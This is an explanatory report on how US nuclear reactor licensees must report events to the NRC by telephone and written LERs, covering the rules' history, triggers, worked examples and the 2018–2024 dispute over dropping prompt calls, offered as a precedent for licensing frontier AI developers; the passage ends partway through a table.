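# How US nuclear reactor event reports lead to inspection, penalties and licence action, and what frontier AI licensing could take from them

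## What a reactor licence requires and why event reporting began

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the US federal agency that licenses and inspects commercial nuclear reactors. Companies that run reactors must report certain failures and accidents to the NRC. They report urgent ones by telephone within hours and a wider set in writing within 60 days. The NRC uses these reports to decide whether to send inspectors, and what the inspectors find can lead to a fine, a shutdown order or, in the most serious cases, loss of the licence. The telephone requirement dates from 1980, and the NRC has revised it several times since. Legislators have recently begun to require companies that train the most capable AI models to report incidents, and the reactor rules are a precedent for tying such a requirement to a licence.

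In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor licensing and oversight regulations, which it has not yet adopted (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). In a letter to the NRC's chairman, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 27 rulemakings under way and said the agency had already reorganised itself and reduced its inspection programme.

### The licence and its limits

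An operating licence permits a company, the licensee, to run a particular reactor at a particular site for a fixed term, which the NRC can renew. The licence comes with conditions, and a licensee that breaks one commits a violation even if nobody was in danger.

The most detailed licence conditions are the technical specifications. These set limits that the reactor must not exceed, list the equipment that must work, require tests, and fix how long each item may be out of service before the licensee has to act, in some cases by shutting down. A plant can therefore run lawfully with some equipment broken for a limited time. For example, the standard technical specifications allow 14 days for the high-pressure system that injects cooling water in some reactors.

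The equipment list follows largely from four safety functions that a plant must always be able to perform: shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, remove leftover heat, contain radioactive material, and limit the consequences of an accident. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the reaction stops, so electric pumps must keep water moving. If the grid fails, emergency diesel generators power the pumps. Plants have two or more redundant sets of such equipment, called trains, each able to do the job alone. A mechanic can take one generator apart while the other stands ready, but the technical specifications limit how long the plant may rely on the remaining one.

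Redundancy of this kind helps only if the trains fail independently. If a pump seizes because someone lubricated it badly, and the same person lubricated its twin the same way, the plant may have had no working pump. This example comes from the 1983 reporting rule, which DeYoung (1983), then director of the NRC's inspection and enforcement office, sent to Congress. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) describes a real case, in which an annual inspection found damaged bearings on both of a plant's emergency diesels. Both had been running, but the licensee still had to report the damage because there was reasonable doubt that either could have kept running for as long as an emergency might require. Much of reporting law tries to catch cases like this, where nothing has happened yet but the backup is weaker than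 everyone assumed.

### Who watches

The licensee does most of the monitoring. It runs the tests, logs faults in a corrective action programme that the NRC can audit, and remains responsible for safety regardless of what inspectors find.

The NRC also stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant. According to the NRC, they visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check that the licensee has fixed the problems it recorded. They also take safety concerns from plant employees and make the agency's initial evaluation of an event. Most live nearby, so the NRC discourages them from socialising with plant staff and limits each posting to seven years. The programme began before the Three Mile Island accident, which led the NRC to extend it to every plant. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*,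 a pilot began in 1974, twenty inspectors took up posts in 1978, and every operating site had them by 1981.

Four regional offices oversee the resident inspectors. The NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector* describes two groups of staff in each region. Branches manage the residents at a few plants and respond first when something happens there, and specialists in fields such as electrical engineering and radiation protection carry out inspections after events. Headquarters manages the inspection programme and runs the Operations Center, which takes the licensees' calls. Under the 2026 reorganisation, the regions answer to a single new inspection office. The agency's executive director told Nuclear News' *NRC reorganization update* (2026) that this would make oversight more consistent. NRC planners left routine decisions about a plant with the regions.

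In March 2026 the Commission also voted for changes to routine inspections. Together with changes from 2025 and others still proposed for security inspections, they would cut routine inspection hours by 38%. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) justifies the cut on the grounds that the fleet's performance has improved since 2000. That may well be right, but the agency will also depend somewhat more on what licensees report, whether voluntarily or because they must.

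### Three Mile Island

In 1979 very little ensured that the NRC would hear of an accident quickly. At 36 seconds after 4:00 a.m. on 28 March, a pump feeding water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, stopped, and then other pumps did too. The time comes from the narrative of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), which Three Mile Island Alert, a local citizens' group, reprints in *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. Over the next hours part of the reactor core melted. About three hours after the first pump stopped, plant staff telephoned the NRC's regional office and reached an answering service.

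Two days later communication was, if anything, worse. Harold Denton of the NRC had a colleague tell Pennsylvania that senior NRC officials recommended an evacuation. The colleague said ten miles downwind, apparently choosing the distance himself. Thomas Gerusky, who ran the state's radiation protection bureau, thought an evacuation unnecessary, and a call to an NRC official at the plant strengthened that view. The state was therefore getting nearly opposite advice from within the NRC. Gerusky tried to phone the governor, found the lines busy, and went to his office to argue against evacuation in person, as Three Mile Island Alert recounts.

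The NRC began by having dedicated telephones installed in every control room, which rang at the Operations Center as soon as someone lifted the receiver. It also sent bulletins and letters asking licensees to call within an hour whenever a reactor was not in a controlled or expected condition. The telephones worked, but in several cases licensees did not call. The NRC's *Notification of Significant Events* (1980) says the requests failed because the bulletins imposed no legal requirement and were too vague about which events counted.

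The Commission therefore issued a rule, 10 CFR 50.72, which took effect on the day it was published, 29 February 1980, without the usual period for public comment. It gave licensees one hour to telephone the NRC about any of twelve types of event. The four gravest were activating the emergency plan, breaching a safety limit, losing control of the plant, and sabotage. For these, the licensee also had to keep the line open until the NRC closed it. The other types included shutdowns required by the technical specifications, errors that could defeat a safety function, any operation of an emergency safety system, unplanned radioactive releases, serious injuries and contamination, and strikes by operators or guards.

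The agency needed reports quickly because it might have to act to protect people, or to answer frightened people about an event that posed no danger. Both reasons have survived every revision of the reporting rules since, and they explain why licensees must still telephone the agency quickly about some events of little technical importance.

### 1983: fewer calls, and a separate written report

The rule was drafted in a hurry, with twelve broad headings and a one-hour deadline, and it produced many reports of minor events. Licensees phoned the NRC when a worker with chest pains went to hospital, when a security computer failed for a few minutes, or when the reading on a vent stack radiation monitor rose by a few percent, with levels still 100,000 times below the plant's limit. Callers often could not say which requirement they were calling under, or whether it was just a courtesy call, so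 the NRC duty officer had to guess how seriously the plant took the matter.

The August 1983 rewrite dropped those categories and set a deadline of either one hour or four hours for the other non-emergency reports. The deadline for declared emergencies stayed at one hour. The Commission refused to shorten it because operators should spend the first minutes of an accident responding to it, not calling the Commission. Lesser events, including most scrams (rapid shutdowns of the nuclear reaction), could wait four hours because the people who had been on shift could still report them while their memory was fresh.

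The draft rule would have required licensees to report any uncontrolled release that led them to evacuate a building. Commenters pointed out that managers might then hesitate to evacuate. The Commission agreed and instead required reports of events that seriously hampered staff in running the plant safely.

The Commission had published a separate rule for the written report, 10 CFR 50.73, a month earlier. The event notification, made by telephone, is for people who may have to act immediately. The written licensee event report (LER) is for engineers who study failures across many plants, looking for trends and for accident precursors, the small failures that could have grown into large ones. These engineers need to know causes and corrective actions, which nobody knows in the first hour.

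Such comparisons also need every plant to report the same things. Before the 1983 rules, part of the duty to report came from each plant's own technical specifications, which set their own deadlines and definitions of a reportable occurrence. These specifications differed from plant to plant, as did operating procedures. The differences hardly matter for an emergency call, because the person who answers can ask questions. But they make failure counts nearly useless for comparing plants, because a plant that must report more kinds of event looks worse than one that must report fewer. The 1983 rules put common criteria in the regulations themselves and, as far as possible, used the same wording for the call and the written report.

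In 1980, Congress required every commercial reactor licence to include a duty to notify the NRC immediately of any accident that could cause an unplanned release of radioactive fission products above the permitted limits. It also allowed the NRC to revoke a licence for a breach of this duty. Citing the intent of Congress, the NRC made notification under all of 50.72 a condition of the licence, although some commenters objected that it could already enforce its own regulations.

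### 2000: matching the deadline to the response

After minor amendments in 1992, the NRC revised the reporting rules in October 2000 based on whether, and how soon, it would act on the information. Only declared emergencies and deliberate emergency departures from a licence's technical specifications still had to be reported within one hour. The deadline was four hours for events where the agency might need to follow developments or respond to public concern, and eight hours for events where it might want to start a special inspection within about a day. The NRC extended the deadline for written reports from 30 to 60 days because finding a root cause sometimes took more than a month, and licensees then had to file corrections.

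The NRC had first proposed to abolish the four-hour reporting tier. North Carolina objected that its radiation officials advise the state's decision-makers and can struggle to get facts from a licensee during an incident unless federal rules set a short deadline. The state got part of what it wanted, as the NRC kept the four-hour deadline for events that prompt a press release or a call to another government agency.

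The revision also narrowed what licensees had to report. They no longer had to report every condition outside the plant's design basis, the set of assumptions its designers had worked from. Travers (2000), in *Rulemaking to Modify the Event Reporting Requirements for Power Reactors*, told the commissioners that this requirement sometimes produced reports of little safety significance. To catch problems like the badly lubricated pump, the NRC instead required licensees to report any single cause that could have stopped two or more trains or channels in different systems from performing a safety function. Licensees also no longer had to report conditions that had ended more than three years before anyone discovered them. The industry had asked for two years, but the NRC chose three because it tracked plant performance over that period.

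Utilities wanted to stop reporting false activations of safety systems, such as one set off by a dropped electrical lead during a test. One commenter argued that the reporting requirement tempted staff to disable those systems during maintenance. The NRC kept the requirement because each false activation is an unplanned test of whether the equipment works, but it let licensees report these events by telephone within 60 days instead of in writing. It also insisted on one common list of the systems whose activation must be reported, repeating the 1983 argument about uniform definitions. The backup feedwater system, for example, does the same job at every plant, but only newer plants' safety documents classed it as a safety feature.

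Of the 27 comment letters on the proposal, 24 came from licensees, two from utility groups and one from a state, so unsurprisingly the revision mostly reduced the burden on licensees. Travers expected no meaningful saving for the NRC itself. The industry still wanted further relief. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* records that a 2018 petition asked the agency to abolish prompt notification for all non-emergency events.

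### The route from event to licence action

1. Something fails, or someone discovers that it could have. The licensee makes the plant safe and checks the event against the reporting criteria.
2. If the event calls for prompt notice, the licensee telephones the Operations Center. The resident inspectors make a first assessment on site.
3. The NRC judges how close the event came to damaging the reactor core, among other things, and decides whether to send a reactive inspection, meaning one that an event has set off. A serious event brings a larger and more independent team.
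4. The licensee files its LER within 60 days if the event meets the written-report criteria.
5. Inspectors record any findings, which are deficiencies in the licensee's performance of more than minor importance. The NRC grades most of them by colour according to risk, and gives certain violations a severity level from I (the worst) to IV. Inspections often stop here. After a routine inspection of the Palisades plant in Michigan, for instance, Ziolkowski (2026), in *Palisades Nuclear Plant*, reported two findings of the lowest colour, green, and treated both violations as "non-cited", so that the NRC recorded them without issuing a formal notice of violation.
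6. For graver violations the NRC turns to escalated enforcement, which includes formal notices and civil penalties. It can also issue an order that modifies, suspends or revokes the licence, and where safety demands it, the order can come first.

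## Which events must be reported, and how quickly

Most events that need a telephone call under 10 CFR 50.72 also need an LER under 10 CFR 50.73, but some events need only one of the two.

The NRC last amended the telephone rule in March 2023 and the LER rule in 2007, according to the July 2026 versions of two pages in the federal government's online regulations, eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* and eCFR's *Licensee event report system*. NRC's *Effective Dates for Sections of Title 10 of the Code of Federal* (2026), which lists the year's rule changes, has no entry for this part of the regulations between 5 June and 27 August, when the list was last reviewed. A separate NRC final rule also amends this part, but to ease the licensing of reactor designs that the Energy or War Department has already authorised. In September the agency proposed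 an overhaul that would change the reporting of non-emergency events, as gHale reported, so some of the present triggers may not last.

Several triggers depend on words such as "seriously" and "significantly". NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73* (2013), usually called NUREG-1022, explains how the agency's staff interpret these words. The guidelines describe what the staff will accept, but they do not bind licensees, since only laws, regulations, licences and orders can. Most of the guidelines' examples come from real plants.

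| Event | Telephone call (50.72) | LER (50.73) |
|---|---|---|
| Declared emergency | 1 hour from the declaration | None |
| Authorised emergency departure from the technical specifications | 1 hour | 60 days |
| Shutdown required by the technical specifications | 4 hours from the start of the shutdown | 60 days, if the plant completes the shutdown |
| Unplanned scram while the reactor is critical (sustaining a chain reaction) | 4 hours | 60 days |
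| Emergency cooling water enters the reactor coolant system, or should have, on a valid signal | 4 hours | 60 days |
| News release, or notice to another government agency, about health, safety or the environment | 4 hours | None |
| Plant or a principal safety barrier seriously degraded | 8 hours | 60 days |
| Unanalysed condition that significantly degrades safety | 8 hours | 60 days |
| Valid actuation of another listed safety system | 8 hours | 60 days |
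| Condition that could have prevented a safety function | 8 hours, only if it exists at the time of discovery | 60 days, even if it has ended |
| Contaminated person taken to an outside medical facility | 8 hours | None |
| Major loss of emergency assessment, response or communications | 8 hours | None |
| Invalid actuation of a listed safety system | None | 60 days, or a call within 60 days |
| Operation or condition that the technical specifications prohibit | None | 60 days |
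| One cause disables two independent trains of a system, or a train in each of several systems | None | 60 days |
| One cause that could have stopped trains in different systems from performing a safety function | None | 60 days |
| Radioactive release above 20 times the concentration limits, averaged over an hour | None | 60 days |
| Actual threat to the plant, or serious hampering of its staff | None | 60 days |

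"None" means only that this trigger does not require a report. The same event may meet another trigger. For example, a fire that threatens the plant will usually lead to a declared emergency, which requires a call within an hour.

### Emergencies and authorised departures

Every plant has an emergency plan with four classes, in rising order of severity: notification of unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. The plant's staff decide which class applies. They must notify state and local agencies first and the NRC immediately afterwards, at most an hour after declaring the emergency. For an alert or higher, they must also start a data link within the same hour to send plant readings to the Operations Center.

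An unusual event can be quite minor. When a small earthquake shook a plant in southern California, the licensee declared an unusual event, called the NRC within 30 minutes, inspected the plant and ended the emergency. It did not file a licensee event report (LER) because the earthquake had not threatened the plant. A licensee in southern Florida declared an unusual event about 24 hours before a hurricane was due, then raised it to an alert when storm damage reduced the pressure in the plant's firefighting water supply. Winds at the site exceeded 140 miles per hour, and the licensee also had to file an LER.

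The hour starts when staff declare an emergency, not when the event begins, so a slow declaration also delays the call. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, warns licensees that putting off a declaration can defeat the emergency response. If staff realise only after an emergency is over that conditions had met the criteria for one, they need not declare it, but the NRC expects a call within an hour of the discovery.

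The other event that operators must report within one hour is a deliberate departure from the technical specifications. The regulations allow this in an emergency if it is immediately necessary to protect people and no permitted action that would protect them equally well is immediately apparent.

### Shutdowns, scrams and safety systems

When the technical specifications force a shutdown, the licensee must call the NRC within four hours of starting to reduce power. It must also file an LER, but only if the plant reaches the first shutdown condition that the specifications require. One licensee had two hours to repair a failed battery charger, ran out of time and began to reduce power. Technicians repaired the charger when the reactor was at 96% power, so the licensee had to call but did not have to file an LER. Neither of these requirements applies if managers choose to shut down for a repair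 that staff could have finished within the allowed time.

Licensees also have four hours to report a scram of a critical reactor or an injection of emergency cooling water. The same deadline applies when the water should have been injected but was not, for example because an operator had locked out the pumps.

For the other listed safety systems, which include backup feedwater, containment sprays and emergency diesel generators, the deadline is eight hours and applies only to valid actuations. An actuation is valid if a real plant condition triggered it, or if an operator started the system on purpose outside a planned test. The NRC training manual gives the example of a diesel generator that starts because voltage has dropped on its safety bus, the switchboard it supplies. If the generator starts because a relay has failed while the voltage is normal, the actuation is invalid.

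An actuation can be valid even if someone's mistake caused it. At one plant, a technician caused a short circuit during a calibration, which cut power to an essential bus and started a diesel generator. The actuation was valid because the bus really had lost power.

Licensees do not have to make a prompt call about invalid actuations, except that they must report any unplanned scram of a critical reactor within four hours, even if a false signal caused it. The LER rule covers most other invalid actuations, but not those that happen after the system has already completed its safety function or while it is properly out of service.

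Neither rule covers actuations that staff planned. A licensee need not report a scram that operators start by hand at the end of a normal shutdown. But at one plant, operators had to scram the reactor under a written procedure after two pumps that circulate water through it stopped. The licensee withdrew its notification because it believed the event was not reportable. The NRC disagreed, because the pump failure had prompted the scram and the procedure was only for responding to it. A licensee must also report a scram that operators start by hand because they expect an automatic one.

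The NRC cares more about why a system started than about the start itself. Backup feedwater starts because something is abnormal, such as low water in a steam generator. The start of emergency service water, which carries heat away to a river or the sea, does not by itself indicate such a disturbance, so the NRC left that system off the list for telephone calls in the 2000 revision. It kept the system on the LER list to estimate how reliable the equipment is. Neither list includes ventilation systems, which most plants' own documents class as safety features although they matter much less to risk.

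### Degraded barriers and unanalysed conditions

A reactor has three principal barriers between its radioactive material and the outside: the metal cladding around the fuel, the pressure boundary of the cooling system, and the containment building. The NRC considers a barrier "seriously degraded" when a material problem abnormally weakens or strains it. A few leaking fuel rods are normal, but staff at one plant projected 6 to 12 failed rods and found about 300 with holes, spread over 136 of the core's 157 fuel assemblies. Machining debris had worn through the cladding. The licensee had to report this because the damage was far more widespread than expected.

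The guidelines set technical limits for some barriers. A flaw in the cooling system's metal counts if it fails the engineering code's acceptance standards. Worn steam generator tubes count only if they no longer meet the plant's criteria for structural strength or for leakage in an accident. Tubes that still meet those criteria don't count, even if some should already have been repaired.

An unanalysed condition is a plant state that the safety analysis does not cover. The Commission said in 1983 that it wanted reports of failures in related equipment, or of conditions that significantly compromise safety. It did not want reports of trivial cases. For example, a plant often has two unrelated pieces of safety equipment out of service at once, which would count under a literal reading because nobody has analysed that exact combination.

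A licensee need not report small pockets of gas in cooling pipes that an earlier analysis found harmless. It must report gas that could hinder the removal of heat from the core, and gas in an instrument line that gives operators a false reading. It must also report if staff find that a system designed to survive any single failure would not do so, or that missing fire barriers would let one fire reach both of the trains needed for a safe shutdown. It need not report a single missing protective wrap if another shutdown train is safe in a separate fire area.

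These are matters of engineering judgement on which competent engineers could disagree. The Commission's policy is that a licensee in doubt should report. A mistaken report does little harm because the licensee can retract it by telephone. One licensee reported widespread fuel damage after tests suggested that 12 assemblies were leaking besides the 4 it had confirmed. Further tests showed that radioactive deposits on the fuel had caused the extra readings, and the licensee withdrew the report with the NRC's approval.

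### Lost safety functions and the single-failure exemption

Both rules cover any condition that "could have prevented" one of the four safety functions. The equipment need not have failed when the plant needed it, as long as there was a reasonable expectation that it would have. Under the guidelines, a licensee must report a condition when three things are true. First, the technical specifications required the system at a time when it was inoperable, meaning that nobody could reasonably rely on it to do its job. Second, the cause was an error, a breakdown or a defect rather than planned maintenance. Third, no redundant equipment in the same system was working.

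That last condition is the single-failure exemption. If one pump breaks but an identical pump can still perform the safety function, this trigger does not apply. Without the exemption, licensees would have to report many ordinary breakdowns that the plant's design already allows for.

The backup has to be in the same system. If a plant loses its emergency generators, it must report the loss even if the grid is still supplying power. Some systems have only one train and so no backup, such as the high-pressure system that injects cooling water in some boiling water reactors. Its failure is reportable even though the plant may lawfully run without it for days. One licensee that found a faulty flow controller in this system called the NRC within 28 minutes. In a system with three or more trains, the licensee must judge whether the ones still working could cope with an accident.

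The exemption also assumes that the failure was random. During a test at one reactor, a control rod stuck. Further testing found three more rods that would not insert and eleven that hesitated before moving. The licensee treated each rod as a separate random failure and concluded that it had nothing to report, but oil had contaminated the air system that drives the rods' valves. The NRC accepted that one stuck rod may be little evidence of a problem with the rest, but it thought several were enough reason to doubt the whole system, even before anyone knew the cause.

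A mistake in a single pump can be reportable for the same reason. Suppose a mechanic fills one pump with the wrong lubricant. If a test is due before anyone services the second pump, and the test would clearly expose the error, the licensee does not have to report it. But if the written procedure specified the wrong lubricant, both pumps would eventually have received it. A licensee that learned of this only when the first pump failed in use would have to report it.

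### One cause, several trains

The LER rule also has two triggers for failures that share a cause. The first applies when one cause makes two independent trains of the same system inoperable, or at least one train in each of several systems. It applies even if a third train still works and keeps the safety function intact. The trains must have been inoperable at the same time, but staff need not have discovered the problems at the same time. At a plant with two reactors, an emergency service water pump fell below its required flow, and another did three days later. Barnacles and other marine growth had fouled both, so the licensee had to file an LER.

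The second trigger covers shared causes that could have disabled trains in different systems, even if the trains were not all inoperable or the plant's safety analysis did not treat them as independent. The NRC first proposed a wider trigger that would have made licensees report any significantly degraded component if similar components in the plant could have the same problem. Most commenters objected strongly, and some said they would have to screen every component failure. The NRC narrowed the trigger and added two exceptions, for normal wear and for dependencies that follow naturally from the approved design.

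Neither trigger requires a telephone call. But if the shared cause has also removed a safety function that the plant needs now, the lost-function trigger requires a call within eight hours.

### Where the two rules part

The time of discovery matters most for a lost safety function. The telephone rule covers a condition that "at the time of discovery" could have prevented the safety function from working, and the LER rule does not contain those words. During a routine shutdown, one licensee found that dirty hydraulic fluid was slowing the valves that close off the main steam lines. The licensee had to file an LER because the valves might have failed to do their job while the reactor was running. It did not have to telephone as well, because the plant was already shut down and did not need the valves when the problem was found.

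The trigger for degraded and unanalysed conditions has no such limit. The guidelines require both a call and an LER even if the condition has ended. The two triggers can overlap, because the guidelines also describe a reportable unanalysed condition as roughly as serious as the loss of a safety function. A licensee that discovers a past loss should therefore check whether it was also a significant unanalysed condition before deciding that no call is due.

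Other triggers require only a call. These include a planned news release, or a notice to another agency, about health, safety or the environment. The NRC needs to know about news releases because reporters usually ring it soon after a licensee issues one, and it has to be able to answer them. The licensee has four hours from when someone with authority approves the release, or from when it tells the press or another agency, if that comes first. One licensee had to call because it told the police and the coast guard that a man fishing at its plant had fallen into the discharge canal and not resurfaced. Another had to call because it told wildlife officials that it had found an endangered sea turtle in its water intake, and the NRC has legal duties towards endangered species. A licensee that told four agencies about five gallons of spilled diesel fuel did not have to call, because the NRC regards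 such notices as routine.

The loss of emergency equipment also requires only a call. For example, a licensee must call the NRC if the sirens around its plant are unable, for more than an hour, to alert a large part of the nearby population. The NRC does not set a fixed percentage of failed sirens that requires a call, because losing 10% of them in a town may matter more than losing half in open country.

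Many events need only an LER. The broadest of these triggers is any operation or condition that the technical specifications prohibit, such as running with broken equipment for longer than they allow. Exceptions include purely administrative requirements, a late test that the equipment then passes, and requirements that the NRC has since relaxed. The threshold for radioactive releases is lower than in the NRC's general radiation rules because the agency is more concerned here with the failure of the licensee's controls than with the harm done by the release. For fires or toxic gas that hinder staff, the test in the guidelines is whether the licensee could seal the affected room for a substantial time and still run the plant safely.

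### When the clock starts and how far back it reaches

The telephone deadlines normally run from when the event occurs, or from when it is discovered if it is already over by then. Within those deadlines, the licensee must call "as soon as practical", though never at the expense of controlling the plant. One call can cover several triggers.

The 60-day deadline for an LER always runs from discovery. If a technician sees a problem on Monday and an engineer confirms it on Friday, the 60 days start on Monday. Some conditions need analysis before anyone can tell whether they are reportable, and for these the NRC expects the licensee to work at a pace that matches the possible danger. Once significant doubts arise about whether the equipment works, the licensee should act, including by reporting, without waiting for certainty.

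A licensee must report a reportable event even if a resident inspector already knew about it or found it. Some licensees have assumed otherwise, but the NRC does not accept a conversation with an inspector in place of the call or the LER.

Both rules cover the three years before the date of discovery. Within that period, the reporting requirement applies whether the reactor was running or shut down, and however important the part that first failed was. The cut-off depends on when the condition existed, even if the mistake that caused it was made earlier. For example, if builders left out an earthquake restraint on a diesel generator decades ago, the condition falls within the three years if the restraint is still missing, but not if someone happened to fit it four years before the discovery. The cut-off does not apply when a plant exceeds one of its safety limits, because a separate regulation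 requires that report.

### Four cases

In one example, a pump that feeds the steam generators fails while the reactor is at full power. The water level drops, the reactor scrams and the backup feedwater system starts. The licensee must call the NRC within four hours because of the scram. The feedwater start alone would have allowed eight hours, so one call within four hours can cover both. A licensee event report (LER) is due within 60 days. The four-hour deadline would still apply if a faulty sensor had caused the scram. If a false signal had started the backup feedwater without a scram, no prompt call would be due, and the licensee could choose between an LER and a telephone report within 60 days.

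**One diesel generator fails a test and mechanics repair it in time.** The plant has two generators. Suppose the technical specifications allow seven days to restore a failed generator, and another eight hours to shut down the reactor if the repair isn't finished. Staff run the test on schedule, and mechanics fix the generator in three days.

The licensee does not have to make a call or submit an LER. The other generator could have supplied the plant, so the single-failure exemption applies. Starting the engine was part of a planned test, so it does not count as an actuation. The plant also did not break its technical specifications. Under the guidelines, a fault found in a timely test is presumed to have begun at the time of the test, unless there is firm evidence that it is older. If the test had been late, the fault would be presumed to have begun on the day the test was due.

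If the second generator was out for maintenance when the first one failed, however, the plant had no emergency power of its own, so the licensee must call the NRC within eight hours and file an LER. An LER could also be due if the fault came from a design weakness that both generators share.

**The same generator turns out to have been broken for longer than allowed.** While looking for the cause, engineers learn that a mechanic assembled a part wrongly 30 days before the test, and that the check after that work could not have revealed the mistake. This is firm evidence that the generator was inoperable for all 30 days, when the limit was seven days and eight hours.

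The licensee must now submit an LER for a condition that its technical specifications prohibited. The single-failure exemption does not apply, because it covers only the lost-function trigger. The report is required even though nobody knew about the fault and mechanics repaired it promptly once it was found. The licensee still does not have to make a telephone report, because 50.72 has no matching trigger. It would be prudent to count the 60 days from the failed test, when staff first saw the problem, rather than from the end of the engineers' review.

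The engineers also need to check whether the other generator was in service throughout those 30 days. If staff had taken it out of service for even a short planned repair, the plant had neither generator during the repair. The plant would then have to report a lost safety function in the LER as well. Because the loss had ended before anyone discovered it, the lost-function trigger would not require a call.

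**A shared defect disables both generators.** While the reactor is running, engineers discover that the same faulty part has made both generators inoperable. The plant lacks a safety function at the time of discovery, so the licensee must call the NRC within eight hours, whether or not the grid is working. If the technical specifications require a shutdown, it must call within four hours of starting to reduce power. In its licensee event report, it must cite both the lost function and the single cause that disabled two trains. If the generators had been inoperable for longer than the specifications allow, it must also cite the prohibited condition.

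This applies even if the second generator has not failed. Reasonable doubt that the two diesels with damaged bearings would have completed a long run under load was enough. If engineers find the defect while the plant is shut down and needs neither generator, the operator does not have to make the lost-function call but must still submit the LER.

### Reactors of any design

These triggers are written for water-cooled reactors. The list of safety systems in 50.72 includes injection and spray systems, and even the hydroelectric units that one plant, Oconee, uses instead of diesel generators. A reactor cooled by gas or molten salt may have no equivalent for many of these.

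In March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, a separate set of regulations for advanced reactors of any type (NRC, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors; Correction*, 2026). It took effect on 29 April. Its notification rule, 10 CFR 53.1630, keeps the deadlines of one, four and eight hours (eCFR, *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*). The rule also keeps, in nearly the same words, the triggers for declared emergencies, authorised departures, required shutdowns, scrams of a critical reactor, degraded barriers, unanalysed conditions and lost emergency capabilities.

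The main change is in the four-hour group. Instead of reporting injections of cooling water, licensees must report any unplanned event in which a significant amount of radioactive material inside the plant moves, changes state or reacts chemically. This requirement describes what can go wrong with the material rather than the equipment meant to prevent it, so it would plausibly cover fuel salt leaking from a pipe in one design and coolant reacting chemically with fuel in another.

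Part 53 has no list of safety systems whose start requires a call. It also omits three other triggers for a call: lost safety functions, news releases and notices to other agencies, and the transport of contaminated people. Some lost safety functions would still require a call as unanalysed conditions, but only if they significantly degraded safety. Licensees may also send four-hour and eight-hour reports by means other than the dedicated telephone system if they confirm that the NRC received them.

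The Part 53 wording is less precise than the list in 50.72. A licensee under 50.72 can look up whether backup feedwater is covered, whereas the Part 53 rule gives no figure for a "significant amount" of radioactive material. The Part 53 rule also still makes some assumptions about design, since it refers to a reactor protection system, the equipment that rapidly shuts down the reactor.

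## The dispute over removing prompt-reporting duties

The nuclear industry has long argued that most of these calls achieve nothing. In August 2018 Bill Pitesa petitioned the NRC on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, to abolish every prompt notification except those for declared emergencies. Licensees would still have filed LERs. The institute argued that licensees already told the resident inspectors about such events, so the NRC could give the inspectors standard guidance on reporting them to NRC managers.

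The NRC answered the petition in *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021). It agreed that the rule was due for a review but rejected most of the institute's reasoning. None of the 16 public comments it received came from a state, and the 11 that fully supported the petition all came from the institute and reactor licensees.

### What the NRC said it used the calls for

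The NRC denied that the calls duplicate what resident inspectors hear. No rule obliges a licensee to tell the resident anything, and the resident may not be there. If a reactor scrams on a Friday night and the resident doesn't learn of it until Monday morning, an agency relying on the resident can't respond over the weekend. The duty officers at the Operations Center are always on call, record every conversation and know whom to alert. The NRC also pointed out that having residents relay the news would presume that the news was useful, and would only move the work from the company to the government.

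The institute also claimed that in almost 40 years the NRC had never acted to protect the public within four or eight hours of a non-emergency call, and that it sent inspection teams after only 1% of such events. The NRC replied with two cases from 2015. In January a winter storm cut off the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts from the grid, and the reactor scrammed. About ten hours later the licensee called again because equipment had failed and the recovery had become complicated. The NRC's incident response centre began monitoring the plant, although conditions never met the criteria for an emergency. Later that year both reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland scrammed, and the NRC decided within about a day to carry out a special inspection.

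Neither case quite refutes the institute, since watching a plant or sending inspectors is not the same as stepping in to protect the public. But the NRC had never justified the calls only by the need to step in. It carried out 140 reactive inspections from 2006 to 2018, though the average fell from about 14 a year through 2012 to about 7 a year after that, with only 4 in 2018.

Both Pilgrim and Calvert Cliffs would have had to call about their scrams even under the narrower rule that NRC staff later proposed. But Pilgrim's second call, about equipment that failed after the scram, would have been required only if the failures met one of the remaining triggers, such as an unanalysed condition.

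The institute had a stronger point about distraction. Licensees said words such as "seriously", "significantly" and "could" led to strenuous debates, within the company or with the NRC, over whether an event was reportable. One commenter estimated that each licensee does 30 to 40 evaluations a year that end in a decision not to call. The NRC accepted that some triggers take work to judge, but noted that a company knows at once when it is issuing a news release. Some members of the public asked whether a licensee with too few staff to decide if an event is reportable has enough staff to respond to it.

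The institute thought that LERs, which the NRC publishes, gave the public enough access. Two private citizens would accept dropping the duplicate calls if the deadline for LERs went back to 30 days. The NRC worried that reports written to a shorter deadline would include less about root causes. Even with a 30-day deadline, a report could arrive much later than a call.

In July 2021 the Commission told its staff to begin a rulemaking, under conditions that the NRC's *Proposed Rule* (2024) repeats. The staff were not to pursue changes that made resident inspectors responsible for gathering, checking and passing on information that licensees now supply. They were also to stop if the benefits did not justify the costs, or if the change would "unacceptably degrade" the agency's situational awareness (its knowledge of what is happening at the plants).

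### The six calls the staff proposed to drop

The staff sent their proposal, SECY-24-0049, to the commissioners on 10 June 2024. It would end six of the eleven kinds of non-emergency call. The staff gave three grounds for removing a requirement: the event is not important to plant safety, it does not need prompt action from the NRC, or the agency can track it in other ways. The table compares what would remain with the reasons the NRC gave in 2021 for wanting the calls.

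| Call to be dropped | What would remain | Why the NRC had wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling water enters the reactor coolant system, or should have | LER and routine inspection | It may need to follow the event as it develops |
| Valid actuation of another listed safety system | LER and routine inspection | It may want to start an inspection within about a day |
| Condition that could have prevented a safety function | LER and routine inspection | It may want to start an inspection within about a day |
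| News release, or notice to another government agency | Routine inspection | It must be able to answer public concern |
| Contaminated person taken to an outside medical facility | Routine inspection | Radioactive material may leave the controlled area |
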